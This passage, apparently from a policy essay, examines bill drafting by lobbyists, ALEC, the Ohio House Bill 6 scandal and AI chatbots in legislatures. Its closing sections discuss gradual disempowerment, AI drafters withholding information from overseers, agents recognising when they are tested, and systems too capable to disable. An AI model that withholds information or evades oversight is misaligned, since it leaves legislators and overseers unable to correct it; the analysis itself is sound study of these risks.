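In *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, Kousser treats term limits as the reverse of an earlier reform that gave many legislatures higher pay, longer sessions and more staff. A state can have both, as Ohio did around 2000, when its legislature had three times as many staff as neighbouring Indiana's but its members had to leave after eight years in either chamber.

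### Experiments on what legislators know

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing at random which legislators receive certain information. In the summer of 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, which legislators were about to vote on in a special session. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

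The New Mexico members were willing to follow their districts but did not know what their districts thought, and none of their usual advisers had told them. This fits the survey in which congressional aides misjudged public opinion. The experiment was small, because the state's lower house has only 70 members, and it concerned voters' opinions, not the contents of a bill.

Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for voters in Michigan to telephone randomly chosen legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. This shows that outsiders can influence votes, though an anti-bullying bill is easy for a politician to support.

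Adam Zelizer's field experiments in a state legislature came closer to testing whether legislators understand bills. He randomly assigned briefings on pending bills and reported in 2019 that members responded both to the briefings and to their colleagues' positions. If cues spread this way, one member's information, accurate or not, can affect several votes.

The largest experiment of this kind, by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Some mayors evidently would have chosen the policy earlier if they had known about it, but most did not change course when told.

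Experiments on information from interest groups have relied more on surveys, such as the one Alexander Furnas and colleagues ran with congressional staff. A survey can show what aides say they would do with a lobbyist's material, but not whether that material ends up in a bill.

None of these experiments told a random half of a legislature about an obscure clause in a bill it was about to pass. That would be the most direct test of whether a drafter's text matches what members want, but it would be hard to run because the legislators who were told would soon tell the others.

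### Who sounds the alarm

Outsiders sometimes run a rough version of that test by finding a clause and objecting to it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this fire-alarm oversight and contrasted it with police patrols, in which legislators look for problems themselves. McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation* that politicians like fire-alarm oversight because they spend no time on problems nobody minds and can take credit for fixing the ones voters bring to them.

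Later research suggests that Congress also actively monitors agencies more than people once thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that oversight was much more frequent and varied than earlier scholars had believed. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is badly designed for it. But Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew much less about when individual legislators choose to act on complaints than about the procedures that let outsiders complain.

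Those procedures protect people better against agencies than against the drafters of bills. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that plans a new rule must announce it, invite comments, respond to the evidence and keep a public record. This gives opponents time to find allies in Congress. A lobbyist who writes a bill has no such duties and can finish it in private before giving it to a sponsor.

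A bill has no effect until legislators approve it, whereas an agency can act first and leave Congress to undo the damage. Legislators therefore have an advantage over drafters that they lack over agencies, but it ends once the bill passes. Repealing a clause then takes a majority in both chambers and usually the signature of a president or governor, so its supporters can keep it by winning over any one of them.

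Alarms also favour people who are already organised. McCubbins concedes that members suffer no political harm when a scattered group fails to take part, because such a group is unlikely to matter at the next election. A clause that costs every household two dollars a year may never produce a complaint.

### The companies that left ALEC

In July 2011 the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group critical of ALEC, published more than 800 of its model bills, but most companies that funded ALEC stayed. After Trayvon Martin's death in February 2012, reporters and campaigners began to ask where Florida's "Stand Your Ground" law and its copies had come from. Color of Change, a civil rights group, pressed companies to stop funding ALEC. Coca-Cola left on 4 April, and Kraft and McDonald's soon followed. On 17 April ALEC closed the task force that had approved the "Stand Your Ground" model bill.

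By late 2013 ALEC had lost about 60 companies and nearly 400 legislators, according to internal documents that *The Guardian* published. Most of the companies' reasons for belonging had nothing to do with guns, but they left because their customers had learned that they were paying an organisation that also promoted gun laws.

The campaign hurt the drafter but had little effect on the laws. Florida kept its statute, and in 2017 its legislature strengthened it by requiring prosecutors to disprove a self-defence claim at a pretrial hearing. By then the members knew the law and the criticism of it well. They may have feared the National Rifle Association, but the simplest explanation is that a majority wanted the law, whoever wrote it. In Florida, at least, the outside text probably did not go against the legislators' wishes.

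### Ohio's House Bill 6

In Ohio, a company that wanted a law helped to choose the person who would control the vote on it. FirstEnergy, an electricity company, had a subsidiary with two unprofitable nuclear plants, which the legislature declined to rescue in 2017. FirstEnergy and its subsidiary then channelled about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, a Republican representative who had been Speaker of the Ohio House until term limits forced him out in 2004. He used much of the money to elect allies, who helped to make him Speaker again in January 2019.

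Ohio's House Bill 6 appeared in April 2019. Evidence in the later criminal case showed that FirstEnergy's side had helped to write it. Sam Randazzo, Ohio's chief utility regulator, also worked on the bill, according to news reports. FirstEnergy later admitted paying him $4.3 million shortly before he took that job.

The bill added a charge to electricity bills to give the nuclear plants about $150 million a year. It also made customers help pay for two old coal plants, one of them in Indiana, and weakened the state's targets for renewable energy and energy saving. A less noticed clause guaranteed part of FirstEnergy's revenue at its 2018 level. The company's chief executive told investors this made about a third of the business "somewhat recession-proof".

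People could see whom the bill helped without a text-matching program. Environmental groups, consumer advocates and gas companies testified against it. The House still gave it final approval, 51 to 38, on 23 July 2019, and Governor Mike DeWine signed it the same day. Opponents then tried to collect the roughly 266,000 signatures needed to force a referendum. Householder's side hired signature gatherers away from them and ran advertisements that linked the petition to China. The petition fell short in October.

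Federal agents arrested Householder on 21 July 2020, and nine days later the House voted 90 to 0 to remove him as Speaker. In March 2021 DeWine signed a law that repealed the nuclear subsidy and the revenue guarantee but left the coal payments and the weaker energy targets in place. A judge had blocked the nuclear charge before customers began paying it. FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy, and he received a 20-year prison sentence.

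Legislators learned almost nothing new about the bill's text from the arrests, but they learned who had paid for its passage, which made it embarrassing to defend. Some members had sincerely wanted to save the plants and the jobs there, and may still have wanted to when they voted for repeal. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had deceived members, and better evidence that members will undo a drafter's work when supporting it becomes politically damaging. The coal payments, which also helped other utilities, had no scandal of their own.

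### Where control held and where it failed

McCubbins, drawing on his work with Arthur Lupia, argues that delegation can succeed if the principal can tell good actions from bad ones, through her own experience or from what others tell her, or if the agent has a reason to care about her interests. In Ohio, many representatives could tell what the bill did, but the Speaker who decided which bills came to a vote sided with the drafters. McCubbins recognises that if legislators themselves join the scheme, proof that they control the text should not reassure the public.

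Rival drafters help most when they can get their version in front of legislators. State officials who objected to the 2025 AI clause had two senators ready to move an amendment. The gas companies and consumer groups that opposed Ohio's House Bill 6 had the same knowledge and motive, but could not get past the Speaker. More time does not guarantee success either. The AI clause was defeated in six weeks, while opponents of House Bill 6 had three months and lost.

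The case for giving legislators their own staff rests on patterns across states, above all that members stopped changing budgets after term limits. These patterns have other possible explanations. The experiments add some support, since officials who received useful information often acted on it. Ohio suggests that staff are not enough, because members who intend to vote for a bad bill can still do so after a large staff has explained it to them.

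The two best-known reversals followed a killing and an arrest, which reporters could explain in a sentence and attach to a name. Most drafting choices never have such visible results. If a definition of "small business" wrongly covers a firm with 60 employees, the owner will probably blame the government in general and pay her accountant to deal with it.

Even when members catch and dismiss a drafter, his text can stay in force. Ohio's representatives removed Householder as Speaker nine days after his arrest, but the state's electricity customers kept paying for the coal plants until August 2025, when a new law ended the subsidy.

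## AI-written drafts in legislatures since 2023

Every drafter described so far, from Middleton Beaman to the people behind Ohio's House Bill 6, had a client or an employer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators and their aides have also used chatbots to draft bills, summarise them and do research, though legislators still cast the votes.

### The first cases

In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked ChatGPT to write a resolution urging Congress to pay attention to AI, and introduced the result. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI. Such a resolution only records the opinion of one chamber, so it would not have become law even if the House had passed it. Around the same time Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read an AI-generated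 speech on the House floor. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* concedes that such early experiments may feel like bids for attention.

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the answer unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them where it came from. He revealed this after the ordinance took effect in November, and said the council would not even have voted on it if he had told them earlier. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent, but later said it would become a trend.

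Councillors could judge a short ordinance on water meters without knowing where it came from, so the secrecy probably did them little harm. But Rosário said the draft included ideas he had not thought of, such as a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. He chose to keep the deadline, and his colleagues had no reason to suspect that it was not his idea.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help write laws, review them and suggest amendments, the Financial Times reported. At the launch, the government forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by 70%. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell what effect these plans have had, because the cabinet prepares federal laws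 in private. The Federal National Council debates the laws and can propose changes but cannot block them, so an unwanted clause would meet less resistance there than in most parliaments.

### State legislators and their chatbots

In a 2024 survey of American legislative staff by the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan association, people from at least eight states said they were using AI tools. Pluribus News (2025) reported that the share of staff using AI in legislative work rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* quotes the association's Will Clark, who thinks the true share is higher because some people won't admit to using AI. These percentages cover any legislative work, so they do not show how many people draft laws with AI.

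Legislators use AI to draft bills for reasons familiar from the history of model bills, such as a lack of staff and time. South Dakota's legislature has about 60 staff, the fewest in the country. Kent Roe, a member of its House, works full-time as a farmland appraiser, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). He runs all his bill drafts through Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to refine them, find similar laws in other states and give them what he calls a "constitutional stress test". To check the answers, Roe asks the same question ten times and trusts the result if about nine answers are similar, according to Hult's *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement* (2026).

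Roe's method catches answers that vary at random, but not a mistake that Grok makes consistently, such as a misunderstanding of the state's property tax law that appears in nine answers out of ten. A chatbot gave John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, a citation to a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either.

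Roe starts with his own text, but his colleague Scott Odenbach has asked Grok for first drafts. Odenbach told Hult that he could not remember which bills. In 2019 some sponsors of model bills could not say where their text came from either, but reporters could look for a matching original. Text that a chatbot writes for one legislator may have no close match for a text-matching program to find.

Kansas legislators told Kansas News Service that they use chatbots for background research as well as summaries. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican, pastes in a bill's wording to find out which states already have it. Altaf Uddin, the legislature's chief information technology officer, opposes using AI to draft bills or amendments for now, because adding or dropping a single "not" can reverse what a bill does. A human drafter can make that mistake too, but Uddin wants evidence that AI is extremely accurate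 before the legislature relies on it.

### What Politico found in the House

In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that AI was straining the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers prepare most of the chamber's bills. He interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Congressional aides and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, which the office then had to repair. One person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spent more time fixing such drafts than writing the bills from scratch would take. Four congressional staff members who help with drafting said AI was becoming routine in the House, and one called this "absolutely terrifying".

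Politico's sources described three kinds of mistake. Some drafts cite the wrong section of existing law. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared this to introducing thousands of bugs into the legal system. Other drafts define terms badly. A bill that defines "state" as one of the 50 states, for example, can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI would miss nuances such as whether money takes the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

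Tax credits, deductions and grants have different effects. A $1,000 credit saves a family $1,000 if the family owes at least that much tax. A $1,000 deduction saves a family taxed at 22% only $220, and a grant also helps a family that owes nothing. If an aide asks for "tax relief for carers", a lawyer will ask which of these the member wants. A chatbot may return a complete bill that uses one of them, and an aide who does not know the difference will not notice that there was a choice.

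TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* contrasts this with the approach of Ward Hussey, the House's longtime chief tax drafter. Members first agreed on a policy in outline. Hussey then questioned their staff about consequences and alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. The House's tax committee abandoned this sequence in the mid-1990s, when its chairman began to require legislative language before members met to amend a bill. Chatbots make it easier to skip the kind of questioning Hussey did, which was already becoming less common. Sources told Politico that aides who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

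The claim that repairs take longer than drafting comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has published timings to test it. Warren Burke, who heads the office, declined to comment to Politico, but his testimony to Congress in March 2026 partly supports the claim. He wrote that text from outside the office, whether produced by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He also wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", which suggests he expected most of the increase to come later.

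The lawyers' experience may also make AI drafts look worse than they are. One staff member told Politico that people who use AI tend not to mention it. A good chatbot draft may therefore pass as an aide's own work, while a bad one attracts attention. Most of these drafts also seem to come from general-purpose chatbots, and their errors do not show what the strongest current systems could do if given the relevant statutes and careful instructions. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

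### The 72 per cent

Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. The figure comes from Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, and covers all requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. The office received 5,623, compared with 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI.

Most of the rise had disappeared a year later. Over the first 13 months of the same Congress, the office received 23,239 requests, compared with 21,979 two years earlier, according to Burke's 2026 testimony. That is an increase of 5.7%. In the 11 months after the first 60 days, the office received 17,616 requests, about 6% fewer than the 18,708 in the earlier Congress. Members seem mainly to have sent their requests sooner.

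The office's workload was also growing before chatbots became popular. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015 and 2016, and 9,709 in 2021 and 2022. AI may still be adding to the lawyers' work, but these figures can't settle the question because a count of requests doesn't measure how long each one takes.

### Tools built for the purpose

Some AI tools are designed for legislative work. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with help from a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". The tool is named after the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions without a budgetary effect out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian had found that some Republican proposals for the 2025 budget law broke the rule. In a summary quoted in Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd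 Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group promised that the tool would generate compliant text and help Republicans "preempt Democrat challenges".

Aides already rewrite bills to satisfy the Congressional Budget Office, and the Byrd Bot applies the same approach to the parliamentarian. It could save members time on clauses that have no chance. It could also help them find a budgetary form for a policy that has little to do with the budget, though the parliamentarian would still judge the result. Senators found such a form without the bot in 2025, when they turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition on federal subsidies.

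The House's lawyers have for some time used a different kind of software, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. It is more limited than a chatbot but much safer, because it returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, so its users know when it has failed. In Iowa, staff of both parties in the state House used a commercial system called Legible in 2025 to analyse bills and track more than 2,000 of them. FiscalNote sells a product that tracks bills, helps to draft them and predicts whether they will pass. The company says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government but has not named the bodies that use the product.

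Government agencies are also starting to use AI for drafting. McQue writes that the Trump administration reportedly plans to write federal transport regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the Department of Education is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to find rules they could simplify, aiming to cut regulation by a third. McQue also listed the Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group as Vulcan's clients, but the company's chief executive denied that either was a client in a comment under the article.

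Outsiders may still catch an AI's mistake when an agency invites comments on a proposed rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that AI will also weaken this safeguard. If people flood agencies with machine-written comments, officials may miss the real ones or start ignoring them all.

### Summaries

A member who relies on a summary needs it to mention anything that would change her vote, as Marjorie Taylor Greene discovered. The Congressional Research Service has tried using AI to write bill summaries and reduce its backlog. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that it had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years and that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

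This is the only systematic test among these cases. The 97% failure rate does not mean that all those summaries were false, because a summary could also fail on coherence, relevance or objectivity. Models improved a great deal during those two years, so the results probably understate what newer ones can do. The service wants $1.6 million a year for specialist staff and a confidential model that it might train on legislative data. It also plans to test five commercial products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the next fiscal year.

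Members and their aides already use AI without waiting for such tests. The day before Donfried testified, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, answered questions about an amendment to the annual defence bill. Her office had filed a summary of the amendment that included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded", which an aide had copied from the chatbot along with its answer. Luna said that most staff use AI. She later said that the aide had used Claude only for the summary, though Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* notes that she had deleted an earlier post that seemed to say Claude had edited the bill.

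The mistake was harmless because anyone could see that the first line made no sense. A fluent summary that left out an exception would have caused more trouble, since other members might have read it instead of the amendment.

### Rules and reviewers

The House announced its first AI policy in September 2024. Under the current guidance, staff may not enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot or use AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that AI may help to write a bill but must not be the "last hand" on it. An aide who reads a chatbot's draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it on has arguably complied, even if he understood little of it.

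In theory, an aide who breaks the rules could lose his job or even go to prison. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen members and staff, and none knew of anyone either chamber had formally disciplined. Most of the staff did not know the rules. In 2025 the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot and made it refuse requests to attack a party or politician. This limit works even if aides don't know the rules, but an aide who dislikes it can use another chatbot.

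Individual offices may go further. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, requires her staff to take AI training, bars them from using AI to generate final products such as speeches, and conducts unannounced checks. In the states, McNally reports, the share of legislative offices with a formal policy grew only from 20% in 2024 to 23.5% in 2025. Idaho's legislative staff agency issued guidance in April 2026 that takes its staff through a real research task. At the fifth step they leave ChatGPT and finish by hand, and they must check every figure before using it.

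None of the House limits on AI use that The Washington Post lists requires members to tell colleagues that AI wrote their bills. Washington State's legislature is considering whether the prompts that staff type into chatbots are public records. If they are, a reporter could compare what an aide asked for with what the bill contains. That would be better evidence than anyone has about instructions to human drafters, many of which are spoken.

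Lawyers still see most drafts. In South Dakota, the Legislative Research Council's legal staff must review every bill before it is introduced, and Hult found lawmakers largely confident that this review and the later votes would catch errors. The U.S. House drafting office told Congress in April 2025 that it had created a "formatting only" service for clients who bring their own text and do not want legal review. The office did this to clear its backlog and did not mention AI as a reason, but an aide with a chatbot's draft can use the service too and get back a bill that looks like the lawyers' work, even though they have not checked what it does.

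The lawyers have less freedom to use AI than the people who send them drafts. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that the lawyers cannot use commercially available AI, although the office has organised a group to evaluate Copilot. The office grew to 78 lawyers in 2025, but 58% of them had less than ten years' service. Experience matters more when lawyers check plausible text for mistakes than when they write the text themselves.

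### Which way it moves lobbyists' influence

AI could most reduce legislators' dependence on lobbyists by helping them with research. In South Dakota, Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and a colleague used her research to amend his bill. A chatbot could also have given the Virginia Democrats who sponsored ALEC bills a list of possible objections within a minute.

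Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of Vermont's House, uses AI to check lobbyists' claims while they are testifying. "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies," she told The Economist. A lobbyist has more reason to be careful if he knows a member can check his claims at once. Before, he might have relied on her having no time. Her account is the only evidence that this works, and the article gives no example. A chatbot can also make a truthful witness look like a liar, particularly on case law, where Hoheisel says it invents the most.

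Better research can also lead a member to an outside group. Priestley used AI to study how other states protect the data they hold and found a California law. She contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's. She chose the group herself, which gave her more control than a member has when a lobbyist arrives with a finished bill. A less careful member who asks AI what other states have done may get wording that ALEC wrote, credited only to the state that passed it.

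Lobbyists have the same tools and usually more time to use them. Both lobbyists and legislators use AI to transcribe hearings so they can follow many committees at once. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that AI could strengthen outside interests if Congress fails to keep up, though it could also narrow the gap between them. The Library of Congress made a similar argument in March 2026 when it requested $5.4 million for an AI platform to support congressional research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

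In 2023 Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, two technologists at Harvard, predicted that lobbyists would use AI to write small, lucrative changes for their clients that legislators were unlikely to notice in large bills (The Washington Times, 2023). *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, 2023) gives an example from before chatbots, a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to privacy campaigners, but Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for it in order to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Priestley says policy staff in Vermont fear that a lobbyist could similarly give a committee chair an AI-written amendment that no legislative lawyer ever sees, though she told McQue that she did not know of a case.

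Legislators are deciding how to regulate the companies that sell chatbots, and those companies also lobby. Priestley wondered whether a chatbot would play down the harms of AI, so she asked one for data on the risks. To her surprise, it gave her evidence that AI systems are risky. One answer can't show whether a company has influenced the many smaller choices a chatbot makes when it drafts a bill on AI, and a member who asks only for a draft will not be looking for those choices.

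## What the human precedent shows about AI drafters

Many plans for governing AI rely on an arrangement legislatures already use, in which one party prepares a decision and a person approves it. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the overseer must be able to override the system, not just be present. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the researcher Ben Green, who found that such rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively and that no evidence shows the rules improve decisions.

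Rabanos and Spaić argue in *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) that a text can be law, and judges can interpret it, even if nobody intended what it says. An AI-written bill that no member of a legislature understood would be as valid as any other once it passed, and nothing in the law would reveal that oversight had failed.

### How a vote could become a formality

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of governments without any AI system seizing power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments would be in a similar position.

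Politicians would keep voting, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A member of Congress now gets those answers from different people, such as a lobbyist, a lawyer in the drafting office and a researcher at the Congressional Research Service, any of whom may notice a problem and tell someone. A single AI system could replace them all. If it made the law much more complicated, people might need another AI system to review its work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states in this direction, because a government that insists on slower human work may fall behind its rivals.

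This argument is about the future, and the historical evidence for it is more about taxes and armies than parliaments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to test it, such as tracking how complex legislation becomes.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a historical case closer to drafting. In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China abolished the post of prime minister so that he alone would govern. No emperor could deal with everything the provinces sent to court, so later emperors relied on the Grand Secretariat, a group of scholars who read each document and attached a slip with a suggested reply. The emperor could approve the suggestion or write his own reply in red ink, which was his privilege. Approving took a moment, but rejecting meant going back to the papers and working out another answer. According to the dynasty's official history, which Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever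 the secretaries proposed. Niu argues that AI drafts have the same effect, because checking a fluent draft properly takes the work that the tool was supposed to save.

Constant approval does not prove that the secretaries governed, any more than an unamended bill proves that its drafter did. Secretaries who feared the emperor would have proposed what he wanted, and he would have approved that too. In at least one open dispute, the emperor got his way. The Jiajing emperor, who came to the throne in 1521, wanted to give his dead father the rank of emperor. Yang Tinghe, the senior grand secretary, refused to draft the orders and left office in 1524. But Jiajing cared intensely about his father's rank, and the secretaries probably had more power over routine replies, which no emperor had time to think about.

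Niu also examines whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, contains any incident from each of ten rich democracies in a given year between 2016 and 2024. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability that the database contained an incident from that country the following year. Niu suggests that efficient administrations may deal with failures internally, so the public never hears of them.

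The evidence for this is weak. The main estimate uses 80 country-years and is significant only at the 10% level, and a second version that does better rests on six countries. Niu concedes that these figures cannot distinguish a government that hides its failures from one that has fewer. They are even weaker evidence about legislatures, because the index measures services such as online tax forms, and the failures in the database include those of private companies. A country could score well on the index even if its parliament's lawyers wrote every bill themselves.

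### Why AI could give legislators more control

The history of legislatures also supports a more hopeful view. Congress has relied on other people's drafts for more than a century, and its members can still reject them, as the Senate did with the clause on state AI laws. Members have kept control without reading everything when some of them learned about a bad clause in time and had a way to change it.

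On this view, legislators are most at risk when they have only a lobbyist to ask. Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators without a committee leadership post relied more on ALEC's model bills than those with several. Congress hired its own drafters, and later its own committee experts, partly to escape this kind of dependence. AI could offer similar help to the many state legislators who will never have a committee's staff.

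A good assistant can also point out the choices it should not make. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents debated and drafted legal articles, producing a range of proposals and a list of articles on which people would have to decide. A lobbyist's draft seldom comes with such a list. If a system reliably identifies the contested choices, it returns some real authority to the legislator.

Keeping the final vote also gives legislators a reason to stay informed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes work by Susan Athey and colleagues in which workers who hand formal authority to an AI system have less reason to learn about the problem themselves. An organisation may therefore do better to leave the decision with the workers, even if the AI system predicts outcomes more accurately. For the same reason, formal authority may be worth keeping even when the people who hold it usually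 follow advice.

All this assumes that AI helps a legislator understand the bill. If the system that wrote a clause also explains it to her, she may feel better informed but still be relying only on the drafter's account of what the clause does. She gains more when she asks a system about a lobbyist's draft that it did not help write.

### What a drafter who knows nearly everything would change

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a drafter has real authority over a share (1 − E)e of bills, where E is the chance that the legislator has mastered a bill and e is the chance that the drafter has. If a senator masters one bill in 100 and her AI system masters 99 in 100, the system has real authority over 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of bills, compared with 81% for the human aide in the earlier example. The drafts that reached the House's lawyers in 2026 suggest that aides using ordinary chatbots are well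 short of this, but a more capable system could come close.

The model treats the system's aims as whatever its drafts tend to favour, so the system need not have wishes of its own. If those aims match the senator's on a share m of bills, she gets the option she would have chosen with full knowledge on a share

E + (1 − E) × e × m

| Share of bills on which aims match | Senator gets her best option | Drafter's choice replaces hers | Neither knows enough to act |
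|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 70% | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 40% | 40% | 59% | 1% |

The AI system has the same real authority in every row. The human aide shares the senator's aims on 70% of bills and gets her the best option on 67%. An AI system that shares her aims equally often does slightly better, because fewer bills fail for lack of knowledge. But if the system shared her aims on fewer than 67% of bills, she would be better off with the aide.

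More ordinary checking barely helps. With a match of 40%, a senator who tripled her effort and mastered three bills in 100 would raise her share of best outcomes only from 40% to 41%. A better match would help her more, but she can't see the match in her own voting record because she approves nearly everything. To estimate it, she would have to pick some bills at random, study them thoroughly and compare what she wanted with what the system wrote. Many members could share that work if some of them still knew enough to do it.

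The model leaves out the size of the losses, so the table counts every mismatch equally, whether it is a slightly clumsy deadline or a clause that ruins an industry. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses Aghion and Tirole's model to argue that a person's right to intervene is worth little without the information needed to use it, and that an AI system that acts strategically may have reason to withhold that information. Human agents are tempted to do the same, but a senator can ask an aide's colleagues, who may know what the aide has left out.

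The human record is therefore reassuring about AI drafters only if legislators can keep the drafter's aims close to their own, or notice when those aims differ.

### Rivals and punishments

Rival drafters have exposed many clauses that legislators missed. AI would not end this rivalry, since a manufacturer and an environmental group can ask the same model for opposite bills. Choices that neither side thinks about are a bigger problem. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects the AI agents that write, interpret and enforce laws to depend on a handful of base models, and warns of a "legal monoculture" in which one model's quirks spread everywhere. If a model habitually defines "state" as one of the 50 states, then a bill, the rival bill and the summaries of both may all leave out Washington, DC, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

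Different instructions may not fully restore the variety among AI drafters. *Behavioural feasible set* gave AI models 20 business dilemmas, each with two possible answers, and varied the circumstances. In one test, Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation after the training companies use to instil their chosen values, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid, or more so. Business dilemmas are very different from a pension bill, so the size of the effect in legislation is unknown. Still, the precedent is weaker for AI, because rivals who rely on the same few models will check each other less on the details, where drafters usually have the most power.

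Punishment is also harder to apply to AI drafters. A legislator can dismiss an aide, and a court sent Larry Householder to prison. Kolt lists possible equivalents for AI agents, such as disabling them, modifying them or confiscating their assets, but gives several reasons to doubt them. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business. People may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether such threats would deter an AI system. A legislator can cancel a subscription to a system but will still be voting on its drafts if most colleagues use it.

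People who use AI to draft laws remain answerable for the text. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, introduced a bill written with ChatGPT's help that included a section attributing any errors to its human authors. An aide who could lose his job over a bad clause has a reason to check it, even if he lacks the skill to do so.

Ordinary members of Congress have never been able to threaten legislative counsel with dismissal. Counsel's mandate and professional code constrain them instead, so losing that threat with AI drafters matters less than it seems. Developers could try to build similar constraints into AI. Kolt would like systems that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as the philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people do in a healthy legal system. But Kolt thinks it would be hard to tell such a system from one that merely behaves well, and notes that AI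 agents often recognise when someone is testing them. Congress learned to trust its drafting lawyers over decades of working with them, and it has no comparable record for any AI model.

### Whose side the drafter is on

Legislators can often guess a human drafter's bias from who employs them. A general-purpose AI model has no client in most disputes, so on bills about meat inspection or warranty repairs, it may well be more neutral than the people who now offer to help draft them.

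An AI model still favours some interests over others, and the user can't easily find out which. *Behavioural feasible set* describes three levels of control: the company that trains the model, the organisation that configures it, and the person who asks the questions. Only the company can change what the training has fixed, and it does not disclose the model's priorities. In the study's ranking tasks, training changed which groups a model ranked first but did not make it neutral. A legislator who knows that ALEC favours low taxes can discount its advice. She can't do that with a preference that neither she nor the company has identified. However, researchers can test a model for bias in a way that no human aide would tolerate.

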